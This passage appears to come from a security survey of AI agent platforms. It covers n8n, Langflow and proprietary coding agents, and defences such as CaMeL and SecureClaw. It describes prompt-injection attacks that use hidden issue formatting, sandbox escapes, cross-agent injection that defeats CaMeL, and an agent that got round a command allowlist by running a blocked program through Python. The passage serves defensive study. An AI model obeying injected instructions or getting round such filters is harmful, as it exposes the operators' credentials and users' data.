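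Authorisation flaws are common. Of the 446 OpenClaw advisories, 77 involve authorisation that a caller could bypass, the largest class, and another 18 involve missing authorisation. ClawAudit's CodeQL version raised a warning in the right file for 15 of those 18. It looks for sensitive functions that never call a known permission check, which works only if the rule's author knows the names of those checks. A check with the right name may still test the wrong thing, as in Langflow, which checked that the caller had logged in.

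Zhang and colleagues suggest inferring the intended policy from the rest of the program. This might have worked on Langflow, because it did check the owner of a flow requested by name. A tester could also create two accounts and try to run one account's flow from the other. This simple test needs no source code, but someone first has to decide that flows should be private.

Misplaced gates are hard to find for the same reason. If the shop's agent pays an invoice without approval, the payment function receives an ordinary account number and amount. AgentFuzz would have nothing to detect, because the function is supposed to make payments. A dominance test on the workflow's graph can find a route around the approval, but only if the owner has specified which step must come first. It can't detect a payment function that sends the money before checking the approval, because both happen inside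 one step of the graph.

A fuzzer could help if it steered the agent towards a payment in a test account and reported a flaw whenever money moved without a matching approval. JAW similarly evaluated its attacks on GitHub workflows by their effect. The shop would have to write the approval rule itself, since a tester can't infer it from the code.

Tools built to find injection also don't look for requests that exhaust an agent's resources. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes a fuzzer that does. The fuzzer found 36 flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents.

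### Two proprietary agents

These tools have mostly examined open-source software. Proprietary products might have fewer of these flaws, since they may go through stricter review. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests their IBM Research team ran on proprietary agents in 2025. In both, the testers could run their own commands on the machines hosting the agent.

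The first product analysed GitHub issues and proposed repairs. Its shell tool allowed only listed commands and blocked certain options, but two of the allowed programs could start other programs through features the developers had overlooked. An attacker only had to open an issue with instructions hidden by its formatting, then wait for a maintainer to tag it for the agent. From the agent's container, the testers could reach storage that held copies of other customers' repositories.

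The assistant also often treated an error quoted in an issue as real, even when it didn't match the code. An attacker could get the assistant to edit its own copy of the code to match the error, which influenced the repair it proposed.

The developers argued that a maintainer who tags an issue consents to everything the agent then does. This argument is weak because the maintainer couldn't see the hidden instructions. Vendors of coding agents make a similar argument about trusted folders, and it has the same weakness.

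The second product let users build agents and write tools for them in Python. A debugging page ran these tools without going through the model, so the model had no opportunity to refuse harmful code. The platform was meant to run users' code, but its container gave that code too much access. The container held certificates and details of internal services, didn't restrict outgoing connections, and kept files between sessions, which could expose one user's data to another.

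Eykholt and colleagues conclude that proprietary agents have weaknesses similar to those of open-source ones. Two products are too few to show how often this is true, but they are enough to show that closed development and formal review don't reliably prevent these flaws. The tests also covered how far an attacker can get after running the first command, which the automated tools mostly leave out.

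### Repairing the flaws

Language models can also write patches. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* tests how well they do this on LiLCVE, a set of 116 vulnerabilities that five reviewers selected by hand from 2,888 records about 230 open-source AI components. In 41 of the vulnerabilities, the attack depends on the model, for example to write code or choose a tool. An attacker can exploit the other 75 without the model, so a tester who only sends prompts would miss them.

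Twenty of the 41 involve code or expressions that the model generated, seven involve database queries, and seven involve tool use. The other seven arise when a program displays or parses the model's output.

The researchers combined five repair agents with four language models, including GPT-5.2-Codex, and gave each of the 20 combinations a description of the flaw but not the fix. A patch had to block the attack and keep the software working. To make the results repeatable, the tests replayed fixed attacks instead of asking a model for a new reply each time.

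On average, the agents' first-attempt success rate was 10.8% lower for flaws that depend on the model than for other vulnerabilities. Sixteen of the 20 combinations repaired nothing in at least one category, but the smallest categories contain only three or four flaws, so this result is less serious than it sounds. Newer models may do better.

On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests but not both. For example, deleting the call to `eval` in the shop's `discount` tool would stop the attack but break the tool. A blocklist in front of `eval` would keep the tool working, but an attacker might get past it, so the researchers tested each patch against several variants of the attack. n8n's December 2025 patch would probably have failed such a test, because Pillar's researchers bypassed it within a day.

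## Limiting what a compromised workflow can do

Patches often arrive late or leave part of a flaw open. GitGuardian, a security firm that searches for leaked credentials, counted 48 CVEs for n8n alone between January 2026 and its study later that year. Operators should assume an attacker will eventually exploit some flaw, and should limit what the attacker can then reach.

### One key for every credential

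n8n's main server runs workflows and also holds the credentials they use, along with the key that decrypts them. Pillar Security calls it "a credential vault by function", according to SecurityWeek. In a default installation, the encrypted credentials are in a database file and the key is in a configuration file on the same machine. An attacker who copies both can decrypt every credential on their own computer, where n8n can't log what they do.

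Before versions 1.123.10 and 2.5.0, the n8n step that runs Git commands let anyone who could edit workflows read any file the n8n process could read (CVE-2026-25053). This flaw alone was enough to get both files. The attacker needed an account or an API token, and GitGuardian found 4,576 n8n tokens for 1,255 host names in public code on GitHub. GitGuardian could reach 896 of those hosts, and 321 accepted at least one token. It doesn't report how many of the 321 ran a vulnerable version, but even on a patched server, an attacker who can create workflows can misuse stored credentials.

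n8n also used the encryption key to derive the secret that signs login tokens. For some users, such as those who log in through their company's identity provider, someone with the key could forge a session without a password. Operators can prevent part of this by giving n8n a separate random secret for signing logins. GitGuardian also found 129 servers whose encryption keys matched weak values already published on GitHub.

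Some protections worked when Pillar's researchers escaped the sandbox on n8n's own cloud service. Cohen reports that the process didn't run as an administrator and couldn't reach the address from which cloud machines fetch their credentials. But the researchers could reach everything available to the n8n process, including internal services that n8n hadn't meant customers to contact.

### Moving credentials out of the workflow engine

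Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions it needs. The simplest way to apply it to n8n is to run several servers. GitGuardian recommends one for each team or application, so that a stolen key exposes only that team's credentials.

An operator can also move credentials into a separate service, but if that service gives the workflow engine any password on request, an attacker who controls the engine can request them all. It is safer for the service to make the outside call itself. In the shop's case, the engine would ask for a $40 refund on a particular order, and the payment service would add the bank key, contact the bank and return the result. An attacker in the engine couldn't steal the key but could still request refunds, unless the service also checked for an approval.

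*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) applies this separation to data as well as actions. When its agent reads an invoice, a gateway keeps the document and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary, such as the vendor, amount and due date. When the agent asks to send the invoice to a manager, a policy engine approves that exact request. A separate program, the executor, confirms that the approval is unused and matches the request before it fetches and sends the invoice. If the agent changes the recipient after the approval, the executor refuses to send the invoice.

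Ma and Schmid tested a defence called SecureClaw with gpt-4o-mini on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. The share of successful attacks fell from 31.48% to 0.64%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 70.10% to 60.82%. On AgentLeak, a benchmark that measures leaks of private data, the leak rate fell from 93.95% to 3.23%. Another defence, Faramesh, stopped every attack on a third benchmark but didn't reduce the AgentLeak rate. Controlling an agent's actions doesn't protect data that the agent already has and can pass to other agents.

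SecureClaw gives no protection if an attacker takes over the gateway or the executor. It still keeps the credentials in one place, but in a smaller program that doesn't evaluate strangers' expressions or run model-written code.

When a tool needs its own credential, the service can issue a token that permits one kind of operation for a few minutes. For example, a token for looking up orders should only allow reading the orders table. As with stolen GitHub tokens, the short lifetime doesn't stop an attacker who uses the token immediately, but the narrow permission limits the damage. The service must also decide itself which tokens each workflow may have, because otherwise an attacker who has compromised the engine could request a broader one.

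### Isolating tools and their network connections

Operating-system isolation limits the harm when a tool runs an attacker's code. The operator runs the tool under its own user account or in its own container, with access only to the files it needs. The shop's `discount` tool needs no files, credentials or network connection. If the operator withholds all three and deletes the container after each call, an attacker who gets `eval` to run their Python code can do little except return a wrong price.

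For n8n, GitGuardian recommends using external task runners with restricted file and network access, and removing steps the team doesn't use, such as those that run Git or shell commands. Cohen suggests making the container's file system read-only. These measures don't help if a function outside the container carries out the attacker's instructions, as Semantic Kernel's download function did.

Restricting outbound traffic makes it harder to send stolen data away. The order tool may need to contact only the database, so a firewall can block every other address. The restriction is less effective when a permitted site lets people publish. In the run-gemini-cli attack, the agent leaked its credentials in a comment on GitHub, a site it needed to reach.

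### Security settings in six coding agents

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much protection such settings give and how much legitimate work they prevent. The researchers first looked for ten security mechanisms in 40 harnesses, the agent frameworks around coding models. They confirmed that the mechanism existed in 205 of the 400 combinations, but users had to turn it on in 109 of those. In another 112, they couldn't tell from the available evidence whether the mechanism existed or was on by default.

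They then tested nine mechanisms in Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot, all running the model GLM-5.2. The 23 coding tasks contained malicious material on five attack surfaces:

- files in the repository
- the agent's instructions and skills
- tool interfaces
- stored knowledge and memory
- outside services and packages

Across 2,500 runs, the researchers checked separately whether the agent had done the requested work and whether the attack had taken effect, for example by changing a protected file. The table shows the share of each kind of check that passed, with each setting off and on:

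| Setting | Attack effects, off | Attack effects, on | Requested work, off | Requested work, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve actions automatically | 29.2% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Command allowlist | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Command blocklist | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Permissions for MCP tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
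| Prompt-injection filter (gptme only) | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |
| Restricted file paths | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Treat the project as untrusted | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100.0% | 80.0% |

Automatic approval is the only setting in the table that removes a protection. When automatic approval was off, a second model reviewed the agent's requests, so the first row doesn't measure how well people review them.

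The blocklist seems to have worked better than the allowlist, but each mechanism had its own tasks and attacks, so the rows aren't directly comparable. The researchers also planted the attacks in advance. An attacker who could reword a command after each failure, as in the attacks on MS-Agent's filter, would probably get past the blocklist more than 1.3% of the time.

Results also varied widely between products, which the averages don't show. Restricting file paths cut attack effects from 100% to zero in Codex CLI and from 90% to zero in gptme, but left them at 97.5% in Claude Code. The lost work in the last row came entirely from Gemini CLI, which would not start in a project marked as untrusted.

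Network isolation prevented legitimate work when the task and the attack both needed network access. In one task, the agent had to install a package from a registry, and the installation also sent data to the attacker. With isolation on, Claude Code couldn't download the package, so both the task and the attack failed. A rule that permitted only the registry's address might have allowed the installation while blocking the attacker's server.

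Qwen Code's allowlist filter rejected a malicious checking program, but the agent then ran the program through Python, which was on the list. In another run, the agent completed the same task without the program.

Dehghantanha's survey concluded that structural controls, such as typed interfaces, isolation and human approval, "reduce risk without guaranteeing robustness". The benchmark supports this, since none of the eight protective settings reduced attack effects to zero overall. The amount of work lost under these settings ranged from almost none to about half. The tests used only one model, so the exact rates may not hold for others.

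### A plan written before the model reads the email

Settings like these apply to every task. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, instead limits the agent to the steps that the user's request requires. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting.

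CaMeL uses two models. The planning model sees the request but not the email, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. Simplified, it looks like this:

```
email   = get_last_email()
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", email)
send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program. The first line fetches the email without showing it to the planning model. The second passes the email to the reading model, which has no tools and must return an email address. The third sends the reminder.

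If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's whole inbox to an attacker, the instruction may affect the reading model's output, but that model can't call tools, and the program has no step that forwards mail. The email can only supply a value to the program, as user input does in a parameterised query.

The reading model can still return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's earlier design, which also used two models, had the same weakness. CaMeL's interpreter therefore tracks where each value came from, much as taint analysis does, but while the program runs. It records that `address` came from the email, and a policy checks the recipient before the last line runs. If the user already trusts the address, CaMeL sends the reminder. Otherwise, it can ask the user.

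CaMeL can't determine which of two unknown addresses is Bob's, so the user has to notice a wrong one when asked to approve it. People who receive many approval requests may start approving them without reading. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date.

### How much work CaMeL prevents

The DeepMind researchers wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, later reran it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with and without policies. The attack columns count only the runs that finished:

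| Policies | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Fixing the plan in advance stopped nearly all of these attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a step that a plan for the task would not contain. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. The policies are probably worth more than this benchmark suggests, because an attacker who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on values such as account numbers, which a fixed plan doesn't protect.

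Two of the five successful attacks came from a task in which the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that carried out whatever operations the file named, so whoever wrote the file controlled the agent again.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL without policies in systems where one agent delegates work to others. It reduced the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it. Weaker models struggled more, even after the researchers added descriptions of each tool's output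 format.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attacks adapted to the model might still succeed.

### Where CaMeL's protection ends

The attacks that remained in that test crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, a user asked a main agent to send Julie a summary of job applications. A second agent fetched the applications from a database that contained a malicious instruction. The main agent then put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Every agent ran CaMeL, but the record of where the text came from was lost when the text passed between them. Google's repository had a similar weakness when one agent's comment started another agent.

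Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by dividing each request into a message and a set of variables. The message can't contain anything derived from a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the variables' contents. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against this version. Its completion rate on the professional tasks was 3.2 percentage points lower than ordinary CaMeL's.

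CaMeL also depends on its interpreter, and Garby and colleagues found several flaws in it. In some programs, secret data could influence a variable without the interpreter marking that variable as secret. Inserting an untrusted value into a longer string could remove the value's label. CaMeL retries failed programs in an ordinary loop that doesn't track values, so repeated attempts could gradually reveal a secret. These flaws are less severe than an n8n sandbox escape because they let data past a policy but don't by themselves run commands on the server.

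Garby and colleagues wrote a small language for agents and used the proof checker Lean to verify that its interpreter tracks values correctly. An agent built in it completed 36 of the 48 banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the bill. The plan had marked the file's contents as trusted. The language allows this because some tasks require it, and the proof doesn't cover whether marking particular contents as trusted is wise.

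Neither design fixes vulnerabilities in the tools it calls or the server it runs on. If `find_order` pastes a customer's name into a database query, a name that passes the policy can still cause an SQL injection. An attacker who sends a malicious flow to Langflow or escapes n8n's expression engine doesn't need to influence a plan.

### Recovery after a compromise

As with Langflow, a patch doesn't cancel stolen keys or reverse an attacker's changes. To recover, operators should first disconnect the server and save its logs and disk. GitGuardian recommends keeping copies of logs outside n8n, because an attacker can delete a malicious workflow after running it. Records from the network, the cloud provider and connected services may still show what the workflow did.

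The operator should then install the fixed version, preferably on a clean machine, because an attacker who ran code may have left other programs behind. The operator should create new credentials after this step. n8n replaced the secrets on its cloud service the day it first patched Pillar's sandbox escape, but Pillar bypassed that patch within a day, so the new secrets may have been exposed to the same kind of attack.

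Cohen advises replacing both n8n's encryption key and every credential stored in n8n. Replacing only the key isn't enough, because the attacker may already have the decrypted passwords. The operator must also revoke the old credentials at the services that issued them, since creating a new API key doesn't necessarily disable the previous one. Replacing and revoking credentials is quicker if each workflow already had its own credential with limited permissions.

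Next, the operator has to compare workflows, prompts and settings with an earlier copy. A test run is not enough, because an attacker can add a step that copies results elsewhere or acts only under certain conditions. Checkpoints and agent memory, such as Ruflo's notes, need the same comparison.

Restoring the server doesn't reverse what it did to other systems. The shop would have to compare its bank's records with its approvals to find false refunds. It would also have to check whether the attacker used the shop's keys to create new accounts or tokens in connected services, because these could keep working after the shop replaced every credential it knew about.
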